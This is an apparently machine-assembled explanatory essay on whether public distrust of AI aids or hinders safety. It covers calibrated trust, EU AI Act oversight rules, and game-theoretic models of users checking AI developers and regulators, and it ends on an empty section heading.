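# Is Public Distrust of AI a Safety Resource or an Obstacle?

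## What trust, distrust and calibrated trust mean

Public distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is the expectation among ordinary people that AI systems, or the companies and governments that run them, may fail or harm them. Officials and technology firms mostly treat it as an obstacle because people who distrust a useful tool don't use it, which delays or prevents its benefits. Others consider distrust useful because doubtful people check a system's output, reject bad systems, complain about faults and press for laws. Both views assume that people's feelings about AI determine what they do about it, but people don't always act on those feelings.

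American opinion shows how loosely worry about AI is linked to use of it. In a Pew survey, one of five compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Yet *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) in the week before its poll, up from 52% in early 2025. The 52% who were more concerned and the 65% who had used a model add up to 117%, so if both polls are right, at least one adult in six was more concerned than excited and had used a large language model in the past week. The hostility also has limits. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) found favourable and unfavourable opinion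 almost level, at 46% and 45%. Still, worry and use are growing together, and explaining why that is not a contradiction requires defining some terms.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the willingness to depend on a system, a company or an institution without checking each thing it does. Research on AI mostly borrows its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

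Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, meaning its competence, honesty and reliability for the task. It is a property of the system, whereas trust is a state of the person. Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what it does and how dependably), process (how it works and whether that method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the person feels about the system.

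People often rely on systems they don't trust, trust systems that have failed, or trust systems they don't use. A clerk whose employer sends every invoice through an AI system may expect it to make mistakes but still act on its output because the job requires it. In the 1990s, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting its automated navigation system after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Operators may also trust an automatic controller but leave it off because they have no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. So growth in chatbot use is weak evidence that trust has risen, and a poll showing widespread worry is weak evidence that anyone has stopped using them.

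### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

If trust and trustworthiness can differ, the natural aim is to make them match. Lee and See draw a graph with a system's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, and they call this calibrated trust. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent trust that falls short of what the system can do.

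Besides the overall level of trust, Lee and See consider its resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and its specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the whole system at all times. Suppose an assistant translates correctly 98% of the time and gives correct legal citations 60% of the time, and its user expects it to be right about 80% of the time on either task. That expectation is close to the average of the two rates, but the user trusts the translations too little and the citations far too much. A general change of attitude would not help, since more suspicion would improve the user's judgment of the citations but worsen their judgment of the translations.

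A person's threshold is how much suspicion it takes before they reject an output, and their discrimination is how well they can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Campaigns to raise or lower public trust in AI mostly move thresholds, and being wary doesn't seem to guarantee good discrimination. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One possible explanation they offer is that trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what a machine can do, but they present this as a guess that needs more study.

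The standard terms for the harm from badly matched trust are misuse and disuse, which Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, in which people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. An example of misuse is an accident, cited by Lee and See, in which pilots let an autopilot fly their Airbus A320 into the ground. The term does not imply bad intent here, as it usually does in AI policy. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

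Parasuraman and Riley trace much of disuse to false alarms. If a fault is present in one case out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every such fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases, a thousand cases will produce about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Operators who learn to ignore that alarm are right that it is usually false, but they will also ignore it when the fault is real. The error lies with designers who set the alarm without considering how rare the fault was. Parasuraman and Riley use the term automation abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform, and they note that such decisions can cause both misuse and disuse.

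### One scale or two

Lee and See use "distrust" to mean trust that falls short of what a system deserves. That makes distrust a mistake by definition and leaves no word for justified suspicion of a bad system. A more useful definition is that people distrust a system when they expect that it or its operator may fail or harm them, which is different from having no view.

Some researchers treat trust and distrust as two separate dimensions, each of which can be high or low. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the four combinations with a chatbot. A new user has neither trust nor distrust because they lack experience with it. A user delighted by its poems has only trust, and may wrongly extend that trust to its scientific references. Someone who has caught it inventing references may have only distrust, and stop using it even for poems. The user in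 the best position has high levels of both, and lets the chatbot write poems but double-checks every reference.

Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that raising trust is a sensible way to address disuse, since it makes people readier to rely on the system. Lowering trust is a poor way to address overtrust, because it reduces reliance on right and wrong outputs alike. Overtrusting users need a reason to hold back when the system is wrong, and Peters and Visser think distrust provides it, because they associate distrust with vigilance and monitoring. They want users to have a "healthy" amount of distrust alongside trust, though they concede that researchers have yet to establish what healthy distrust consists of.

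Some evidence suggests that trust and distrust are two separate dimensions. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work and rate them on the most widely used trust questionnaire, which has seven positive statements and five negative ones. The questionnaire's developers had combined the two sets into a single score because they were almost perfect opposites, with correlations around −0.95 (−1 would be perfect). In the new data, a single score fitted badly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*, found a sharper separation among 752 politicians, officials, company managers and others who deal professionally with regulatory agencies in nine countries. After controls, the correlation between trusting an agency and being watchful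 towards it was only −0.187, and many respondents reported high levels of both.

Defenders of a single scale have good replies. People sometimes answer negative statements differently just because of the wording, and Scharowski and colleagues accept that this alone could produce a second factor. The two attitudes may also have different objects. Someone who trusts the poems and distrusts the references could hold a position on two ordinary scales, one for each task, and Verhoest and colleagues grant that narrower questions might make trust and distrust appear as opposites again. Their measure of distrust is also open to doubt, since a prudent company monitors any agency with power over it, even one it thinks highly of. Some evidence also supports a single scale. In *The Same or Different?* (2022), players met either trusting or distrusting behaviour over several rounds of a game. Their reports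 of trust and of distrust were highly correlated, and the treatment had comparable effects on both. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill, in *Trust and distrust*, had 56 employees sort cards describing their feelings at work and found little sign of the two existing together, although they did appear to be different feelings.

The number of dimensions remains unsettled, but questions of safety may not require an answer. On either account, a person can depend on a system for one task and watch it closely on another. A single survey score for "trust in AI" is inadequate on both accounts, because a middling score may come from someone who has thought hard about where AI fails or from someone who has never thought about it.

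### Whom people distrust, and from what position

"Distrust of AI" can also mean distrust of the system, the company or the regulator. People who distrust the system expect it to give wrong answers. Those who distrust the company expect it to hide faults or put revenue before safety, though they may think its product is good. Others may distrust the regulator, meaning whatever public body is supposed to keep the company honest. These attitudes need not rise and fall together. Lee and See found no reliable relationship between trust in institutions generally and trust in a particular agent. The grounds for trust also differ. Employees judge a supervisor by ability, integrity and goodwill, and their organisation by whether it treats them fairly and supports them. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), which combines polling with qualitative research,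 found dislike of AI companies and their leaders alongside regular use of AI by many Americans, even for health questions, though not necessarily in the same people.

How people can act on distrust depends on whether they are users of an AI system, people affected by its decisions, or citizens. Users see the output and can test it, ignore it or stop using the system. People affected by a decision, such as applicants turned down for credit because of a model's score, often see only the result and may not know that a model was involved. They cannot opt out and can only complain or appeal. Citizens can vote, campaign and answer pollsters even if they have no contact with the system. Most people occupy all three positions in the course of a week, but surveys usually question them as citizens and laboratory experiments nearly always test them as users. Applying a result from one position to another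 therefore requires an argument.

### Four ways distrust could make AI safer

Distrust of AI protects people only if it leads someone to do one of four things: check outputs, refuse to use AI, report faults or demand rules. Each action works only under certain conditions, and whether evidence about distrust counts for or against its value as a safeguard depends on whether those conditions held.

Checking outputs requires discrimination and a monitoring cost (the time, money or skill a check takes) that is low enough for the stakes. A traveller can verify a suggested train time in seconds, but a patient cannot verify the reading of a scan. The model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that fewer errors get through when outputs are easier to verify because they come with sources or tests, whereas greater accuracy alone mainly saves the worker time. Checking is hardest for silent failures,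 which are errors that show no sign until someone looks for them. An invented reference, for example, looks just like a real one until a reader tries to find it.

Refusing to use an AI system helps safety only if people refuse the right systems and have an alternative that is at least as safe; otherwise, it is disuse. Refusal also has to leave the supplier worse off. A hospital that turns down a faulty diagnostic tool protects its own patients, but the tool stays on sale to other hospitals. The game-theoretic model in *Trust or Check?* (2026) has a stable outcome in which users adopt nothing and developers keep offering unsafe systems.

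A report can help only if somebody first notices the fault, which again is unlikely when the failure is silent. The report then needs a correction route, which is a way for doubt to reach a person who is both able and obliged to fix the problem. A complaints form that feeds an unread inbox doesn't provide one. False alarms also matter here, because if distrustful people report everything, the people who receive the reports will learn to discount them, including the few that matter.

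Demanding rules is the only one of the four that can protect people who have no suspicions of their own, but it also depends on the most conditions. The demand must be definite enough to write into law, and legislators must act on it. A regulator must then have the access and expertise to inspect AI systems and the power to penalise the companies behind them. Distrust can lead people to demand rules, but it can just as easily prevent those rules from being made or enforced. Navigator Research found that Americans wanted lawmakers to rein in AI but trusted neither party to do so, and such voters may give a politician little credit for trying.

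## The case for raising trust and the case against it

The governments that would have to write rules for AI have an interest in public trust because they expect people who trust AI to use it more. Official documents since 2020 mostly treat public trust as a condition for adoption. They also propose safeguards, some of which would make AI systems safer. But officials who want trust to increase adoption and citizens who want protection may support the same safeguard and still disagree about whether it has worked.

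### How governments treat trust

The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which prepared the way for the European Union's AI Act, names lack of trust as "a main factor holding back" the uptake of AI, along with lack of investment and skills. The Commission reasoned that people feared being left powerless against algorithms they couldn't inspect, and that a clear legal framework would build their trust and so speed up adoption. It also wanted hospitals, public administrations and transport operators to start using AI quickly. The research organisation GovAI supported rules of this kind. Its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* warns that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust the industry needs. On this view, safety rules help the industry as well as the public.

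The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, restates that it should both encourage wider use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and strongly protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

In memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to adopt AI faster and made public trust one of three priorities. The part on trust is mostly a list of safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train their operators and arrange human oversight. They must also offer people a human review and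 a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and stop using any system that doesn't comply.

The review and appeal requirements could give a citizen who doubts a decision a way to have it corrected. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, although the agency must normally publish a summary of its reasons. The memo also creates no rights for the public, which leaves enforcement to officials.

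Two national plans from 2025 focus more openly on adoption. The White House's AI Action Plan attributes slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare partly to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, and partly to complex regulation and a lack of clear standards. It proposes test sites where companies can try AI under supervision, and national standards for particular industries. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the British government, recommends giving regulators more AI expertise. To increase trust and adoption, it also recommends government support for "assurance" tools, which assess whether a system performs as its maker claims.

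All these governments hope to win trust largely by making AI more trustworthy. Trust is a problematic aim, however, because some measures that improve safety also reduce trust. If an agency publishes an audit showing that its benefits software wrongly accuses people of fraud, fewer people will trust the software, with good reason. An official who judges policy by uptake would have to count the audit as a setback and a reassuring label as a success, even if the label changed nothing about the software.

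### The AI Act's measures against overtrust

Two articles of the AI Act are meant to help people judge when not to rely on AI. One is Article 4, which from February 2025 required companies that provide AI systems and organisations that deploy them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Act's definition of literacy covers AI's risks and potential harms as well as its opportunities, according to the *AI literacy* page of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

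The July 2026 amendment weakened that duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Legislators cited the burden on smaller firms as one reason. An earlier draft from the Council of the European Union would have shifted the duty from companies to member states and the Commission.

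According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. If a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police, migration and border authorities.

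Article 14 does not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for a list of high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they will apply from August 2028, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The requirements were postponed because the technical standards and the bodies meant to assess compliance weren't ready.

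Even when Article 14 applies, its clause on awareness may achieve little. It sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch, and people who know about automation bias can still be subject to it. The two-person rule is more promising because it requires someone to check. Both articles also deal mainly with the people who operate AI, so a job applicant whom a system wrongly rejects gets no literacy training and can't override the decision.

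### The argument for raising trust

The argument behind these policies is that AI brings large benefits and distrust keeps people from using it, so governments should raise trust. The argument is strongest for systems that already work well. If a hospital's software detects dangerous infections hours before the staff do, and doctors ignore it because they distrust computers, some patients will die who could have been saved.

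But the benefits of AI vary by system and depend on how users handle errors. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 letters and gets 95 right. Each correct draft saves ten minutes, and each uncaught error takes four hours to fix. A user who checks nothing saves 950 minutes but loses 1,200 to errors, a net loss of 250 minutes. If the user spends two minutes checking each draft and catches three of the five errors, checking takes 200 minutes and fixing the other two errors takes 480, which leaves a net gain of 270 minutes.

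Suppose a better assistant gets 99 drafts right. A user who checks nothing gains 750 minutes, while one who checks every draft, with the same 60% chance of catching an error, gains 694 on average. Checking every draft therefore turns a loss into a gain with the first assistant but wastes about an hour with the second, so users need to know which assistant they have to decide whether to check.

There is also reason to doubt that distrust keeps people from using AI. In the United States, worry about AI and use of it have risen together, and people who are subject to an AI system's decisions usually can't opt out. Officials also give other reasons for slow adoption. In a White House (2025) announcement of M-25-21, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the agencies' slow progress largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. The Commission cited investment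 and skills as well as trust. Distrust may well matter too, but these accounts don't show how much more people would use AI if distrust disappeared.

When distrust keeps people from using AI, it harms them only if the AI is better than their alternative. A patient who refuses a poor diagnostic tool and sees a good doctor instead is better off. Even if we knew that distrust did more harm than good overall, it would not follow that governments should raise trust in AI generally, since that would make people more willing to accept bad systems as well as good ones.

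### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the aim of increasing trust. In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill pointed out that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust. O'Neill thinks a sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. O'Neill might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class but not to drive the school minibus. A poll that asks whether people trust teachers can't capture that distinction.

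O'Neill also thinks it is a mistake to talk of rebuilding trust, because trust is something other people give. The most a company or government can do is be trustworthy and give good evidence of it. On this view, the Commission was right to offer people legal protection but wrong if it expected trust in return. A person who looks at the evidence and decides not to trust an AI system may be doing what O'Neill wants.

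The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt doubt that compliance with the AI Act is good evidence that a system is trustworthy. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), they argue that the Act conflates being trustworthy with having acceptable risks. To decide that a risk is acceptable, someone has to weigh harms against benefits on behalf of society, which doesn't settle whether a given person should depend on the system.

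A scanner might miss 2% of tumours where radiologists miss 3%, and a regulator could reasonably accept that risk. But if nearly all the missed tumours were in patients with one type of tissue, those patients would have good reason not to depend on the scanner. The regulator's decision might still be correct for the population, but patients with that type of tissue who knew only that the scanner had been approved would trust it too much.

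Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU AI Act may not produce trust. They also warned that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are. Some people may take compliance with the Act as a guarantee, and others may refuse a system that deserves their trust.

Defenders of the Act can reply that every system carries some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable, and that a public standard outsiders can inspect is better evidence than a company's assurance. That seems right, but compliance is still only one piece of evidence, and people may reasonably want to know what the standard left out.

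### Distrust of a certified system

A harder case for the Act's approach is a system that meets every requirement and still gives people reason for suspicion. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes software that estimates a person's future risk of a wide range of illnesses. Independent agencies have certified the software, and a health insurer uses its estimates to raise premiums or refuse cover. Paaßen and colleagues think a customer could still be justified in distrusting it, because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate risk, the customer can't see how the software makes its estimates, and perhaps no machine should make such a decision.

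These reasons aren't equally strong. Auditors could find out whether the insurer was overestimating by comparing the scores with customers' later illnesses. Paaßen and colleagues say the incentive justifies distrust even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone. That is reasonable for a customer who hasn't seen such an audit, but less so for one who has. But no audit could refute the belief that machines should never decide such matters.

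The customer may also distrust the software because they expect it to be accurate. The insurer wants accurate scores in order to charge sick people more, so this reason for distrust gets stronger as the software improves. Certifying the software as accurate would only confirm the customer's expectation that it will harm them.

Paaßen and colleagues apply the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which results from a person's own decision, and danger, which comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the software, but the customer had no part in that decision, so for the customer the software is a danger. Luhmann holds that only someone who takes a risk can trust, so it makes little sense to ask the customer to trust the software. The customer can still, as a citizen, question whether insurers should use it.

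Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" to mean a justified, careful stance towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. This stance can draw on feelings as well as reasons, including the intuition that something about the use is not right. They also suggest that human oversight depends on some distrust, since overseers who never expect a failure will have no reason to intervene. This is more demanding than the awareness in Article 14, which a warning might satisfy.

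The definition's main weakness is that it is very broad. A feeling that something is wrong can come from experience of discrimination or from a rumour. Paaßen and colleagues respond by asking what the distrust relies on. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis may be relying on years of seeing similar patients, and a computer scientist with no medical training may recognise a flaw in the image. Healthy distrust must have some connection to what the system does or is meant to do.

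That test rules out some groundless fears but can't identify every mistake. The doctor's experience may be out of date, which may even be why the hospital bought the software. Paaßen and colleagues also cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls a distrustful frame of mind a "double-edged sword" because it makes people less likely to believe false information but more likely to disbelieve true information. It raises suspicion of everything and may not make people better at telling the two apart.

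Paaßen and colleagues raise the objection about delay themselves, asking how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over their distrust. They answer that delay is warranted for many current uses, because AI systems have a history of discrimination, surveillance and data theft, and because people need time to learn about a proposed use and decide whether they want it. This is a good argument for caution about a new welfare or policing system. It is much weaker when a system has a long record of good results and every month of waiting harms patients, and Paaßen and colleagues don't estimate that harm.

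### Misplaced distrust and its causes

Distrust is sometimes a mistake. Starke and Ienca (2024), in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, argue that both attitudes can be misplaced in medicine, and they classify the ways each can go wrong instead of defining good trust. Their approach helps correct the habit of treating refusal as the safe choice. A doctor who rejects an AI's correct diagnosis can harm the patient just as much as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis.

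Misplaced distrust can also be hard to correct. People who never use a system don't see it succeed, so they have little chance to learn they were wrong, whereas people who trust a bad system may find out when it fails, unless its failures have no visible signs.

Even so, the remedy for distrust may be to change the system rather than the public's attitude. In *Humble Machines* (2022), Bran Knowles, Jason D'Cruz and colleagues propose that people distrust AI partly because they have good reason to fear it will misjudge them. Designers often focus on errors that cost their clients money and neglect the harm of rejecting people who deserved acceptance. Knowles and colleagues call the resulting systems "distrustful", though the attitude belongs to the people who decide how strict the system should be.

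Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 900 of them would repay. A cautious lender sets its software to reject doubtful cases, and the software rejects 90 of the 100 applicants who would default, along with 300 who would repay. Only 10 of the 610 loans go unpaid, so the lender is pleased with the software. But 300 of the 390 rejected applicants, or 77%, would have repaid. The lender never finds this out because it only sees whether people repay the loans it makes.

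If those applicants come to distrust AI, a campaign to reassure them would not address the cause. Knowles and colleagues recommend "humble trust", which means designing and using a system in a way that gives proper weight to the harm of wrongly rejecting people. The lender would probably then accept more applicants and have more unpaid loans.

Knowles and colleagues present this as a theory of one possible reason for distrust. It can't be the only reason, because people also worry about chatbots, which don't decide whether their users get a loan. But the theory weakens the simple case for raising trust. If bad experiences cause distrust, then low use of AI partly results from bad systems, and persuading people to use those systems would expose more people to the same treatment.

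Calibrated trust, in Lee and See's sense of trust that matches what a system can do, may also require more knowledge than the public can have. Paaßen and colleagues concede that complexity, corporate secrecy and lack of time keep most people from forming a sound judgment of a technology, and that people who do form one may have to use the system anyway because their employer or a welfare office requires it. They accept that individual distrust may therefore be less useful than regulation, but people would then need to know whether to trust the regulator.

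O'Neill's talk describes how people can judge trustworthiness with less knowledge. A trustworthy party can make itself vulnerable to the people who depend on it. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. A customer can trust the shop without knowing how it makes or buys socks, because the shop bears the cost if something is wrong. For AI, an equivalent might be automatic compensation for wrong decisions, or an appeal to an official who can reverse them.

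A guarantee works better when customers can detect the failure themselves. A customer can see that socks are the wrong colour, but someone whose insurance score is too high may never know. A guarantee against hidden failures does little unless somebody else looks for them, so people would still depend on auditors or regulators whose work they can't easily check.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

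Several parts of this dispute are factual questions that researchers can investigate. They can measure how much distrust reduces the use of good systems, and whether distrustful people catch more errors or simply reject more of everything. They can compare the failures of certified and uncertified systems, and see whether a right of appeal makes people more willing to depend on a system. They can also test the theory in *Humble Machines*. If it is right, people wrongly rejected by an algorithm should distrust AI more than similar people it accepted.

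Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the answers to those questions. Two people could agree that the insurer's scores were accurate and that nobody was overcharged, but still disagree about whether insurers should charge people more for illnesses they haven't had yet. Lenders and applicants may differ over how many good borrowers it is fair to reject to avoid one unpaid loan. People also differ on whether someone is entitled to refuse a machine's decision when the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person would, and on how much benefit the majority should give up to protect a minority.

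Deciding whether an AI system's risk is acceptable involves a factual question about how often it fails and for whom, and a question of values about how often it should be allowed to fail. Officials who describe all opposition to AI as a lack of trust risk treating people who disagree with them about values as if they were just badly informed.

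## What formal models say about trusting and checking

A formal model can show how many suspicious users it would take to make AI developers behave better, and what would have to be true for the suspicion to work. Whether it does work is a factual question that no model can settle.

The game-theoretic model in *Trust or Check?* defines trust as checking less often. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) defend that definition in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. Game theorists had usually measured trust by how often players cooperate, which makes it impossible to ask whether trust causes cooperation. Treating trust as a state of mind avoids that problem, but outsiders can't see a state of mind the way they can see checking. The definition also explains what people gain from trusting. They save the time and effort of checking, for example, whether an online seller's reviews are genuine. But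 the definition misdescribes some people. A clerk who expects errors but has no time to look for them counts as trusting in these models.

### Users, developers and the price of a check

In the game, one user deals with one developer over several rounds. The developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. Building a safe system costs extra, and an unsafe developer pays a fine whenever a user adopts its product. Adopting a safe system gives the user a benefit. If the system is unsafe, that benefit is multiplied by an "unsafe factor", which is negative if the system does net harm.

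Users have five strategies. Blind adopters always use the system and never check it, and abstainers never use it. Constant checkers try the system once, check the developer's conduct every round, and keep using the system only while the last check found that conduct safe. More trusting checkers start the same way but, after three safe rounds in a row, keep using the system and check only a quarter of the time. More distrustful checkers stop using the system after three unsafe rounds in a row, and from then on check only a quarter of the time to see whether the developer has improved. Users and developers copy whichever strategies bring higher payoffs in their own group, so nobody in the model has to be fully rational.

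The table shows average earnings per round over ten rounds when adoption is worth 4 to each side, safety costs 0.5, the fine is 0.1 and the unsafe factor is −0.2. The monitoring cost, m, is the cost of one check. These values come from the paper's simulations and don't describe any real market.

| User's strategy | User, with safe developer | User, with unsafe developer | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
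|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind adopter | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Constant checker | 4 − m | −0.08 − m | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Trusts after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475m | −0.08 − m | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Gives up after three unsafe rounds | 4 − m | −0.08 − 0.475m | 3.5 | 0.39 |

If nobody checks, unsafe development earns 3.9 per round and safe development earns 3.5, so developers choose unsafe development. If everybody checks, an unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds and averages 0.39 per round, while a safe developer still earns 3.5.

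Now suppose a share q of users always check and the rest adopt without checking. An unsafe developer's average payoff is 3.9(1 − q) + 0.39q, or 3.9 − 3.51q. This falls below the safe developer's 3.5 when q is greater than 0.4/3.51, which is about 11%. Above that share, developers do better by being safe, so the users who never check get safe systems too.

The share of users who have to check depends heavily on the gap between the cost of safety and the fine. If safety cost 2 instead of 0.5, about 54% of users would have to check. If safety cost 0.5 and the fine were 0.4, 3% would have to check, and if the fine were above 0.5, nobody would.

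### The free-rider problem

The share of users who check will reach eleven per cent only if that many find checking worthwhile. Let s be the share of developers who are unsafe. A blind adopter earns 4(1 − s) − 0.8s on average, and a constant checker earns 4(1 − s) − 0.08s − m. The checker therefore earns 0.72s − m more than the blind adopter, so checking is better only when s exceeds m/0.72.

If each check reduces the checker's payoff by 0.1, constant checking beats blind adoption only when at least 14% of developers are unsafe. If the reduction is 0.5, an eighth of the benefit of a safe system, the threshold is 69%. Above 0.72, constant checking never beats blind adoption. Checking less often after three good rounds reduces the payoff lost to checking and lowers the 14% threshold to about 7%, but it can't lower it to zero.

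This creates a free-rider problem. Checkers make developers safe, but once developers are safe, checking brings no benefit, so checkers do better by joining the blind adopters. When enough of them have switched, developers again gain from being unsafe. *Trust or Check?* proves that with any positive monitoring cost, a population made up only of checkers and safe developers is never stable.

In the simulations, all developers become safe when the monitoring cost is low, and the more distrustful kind of checker becomes the most common type of user. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, the market cycles. More users adopt without checking while systems are safe, developers then start cutting corners, more users check in response, and developers become safe again.

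When checking costs 1, the market collapses. Blind adopters take over at first because checking is too expensive, and developers exploit them. Once more than 83% of developers are unsafe, blind adoption is worse than not using AI, so users leave. They don't come back, because a developer who invests in safety at that point pays 0.5 a round and has no customers.

Markets survive higher costs in a second set of simulations, where users and developers learn by trial and error instead of copying each other. These markets stay largely safe at a cost of 1 but collapse by 2. When users and developers experiment more, 56% of developers are still safe even at a cost of 2. When they learn fast and experiment little, safety disappears at a cost of 1. Experimenting seems to help because it keeps a few checkers in the population after checking has stopped benefiting them, which is enough to keep developers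 safe.

Economists have a similar theory about consumers, the "informed minority" hypothesis. It holds that if enough buyers compare prices or read contract terms, competing sellers will offer everyone a fair deal, because they can't tell which buyers are informed. In a numerical example by the legal scholar Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde, a third of buyers is enough.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether such a minority exists for software licences. They tracked 45,091 households' visits to the sites of 66 software companies for a month. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence for even a second, and most of those left too soon to have read much of it. In the journal version (2014), they covered 90 companies and found the same rate. They also estimated in the 2009 paper that it would cost a seller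 less to lose every informed buyer than to offer one favourable term, maintenance and support. That would probably still be true if there were ten or even a hundred times as many informed buyers.

Licences are a hard test of whether people check, because the events they cover are unlikely and a buyer can't change the wording. Someone who checks an AI system's answer may avoid a mistake that same afternoon, so they have a reason to check even if other people already do. Shoppers were also more likely to open the licences of small companies and of slightly suspicious products such as freeware, so distrust did guide what little checking there was. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that the 11% will turn up. A safety evaluation of an AI model is more like a licence than a train time, because it is slow to read and most of the benefit goes to other people.

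### Fines, and regulators who may not enforce them

*Trust or Check?* identifies three main stable outcomes, which are states that persist when a few people change their behavior. If unsafe systems do net harm, a market where nobody adopts AI and every developer is unsafe is stable, however large the fine. A user who tries AI again loses 0.8 a round, so even under a strict law, the public could refuse AI and developers could see no point in making it safe.

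If unsafe systems are still somewhat useful, and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety, people keep using unsafe systems indefinitely. Suppose the unsafe factor is 0.2. A blind adopter then gets 0.8 a round from an unsafe system, while a constant checker who walks away gets 0.08 minus the cost of checking. Distrust leaves each user worse off, although all of them would be better off with safe systems, which are worth 4. Users in the game have no safer rival system to switch to.

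The desirable outcome, in which everyone adopts safe systems, is stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. The paper concludes that occasional checks must also be practical for users, but its stability condition doesn't depend on checking. A safe market stays safe even if everyone adopts without checking, because the model fines every unsafe developer who has customers, whether or not anyone has checked. Public suspicion adds little when enforcement is that reliable.

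Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, drop the assumption that enforcement is reliable. Their model has users, developers and regulators, and regulators can choose whether to pay to enforce the rules. In the basic version, a regulator always does better by not enforcing them, however severe the penalty for developers. Developers know this, so they build unsafe systems, which users adopt only if even an unsafe system is of some use to them.

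Paying regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch helps only some of the time. Once enforcement makes developers safe, regulators have nobody left to catch, so enforcement lapses and unsafe systems return.

Another remedy relies on users learning whether a regulator has a good reputation and adopting AI only if it does. The regulator's funding, worth 4 in the simulations, depends on adoption, so a regulator that shirks loses it. If enforcement costs 0.5, an honest regulator gains 3.5, and the model can settle on safe systems, real enforcement and full adoption. If enforcement costs 5, an honest regulator loses 1 and the remedy fails. Users who check reputations can then be worse off than trusting users, because they turn down systems that would have done them some good.

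In *Trust or Check?*, users have to examine each developer. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, they only have to judge the regulator, which is far less work and better suited to people who can't test an AI system themselves. But that judgment takes no effort in the model, because regulators' reputations are public and accurate. The version with conditional trust also has no blind adopters, so nobody can free-ride. In reality, finding out whether an agency inspects AI properly may be harder than checking a chatbot's answer. Whether distrustful societies get better regulators is a separate empirical question.

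### Suspicion and discrimination

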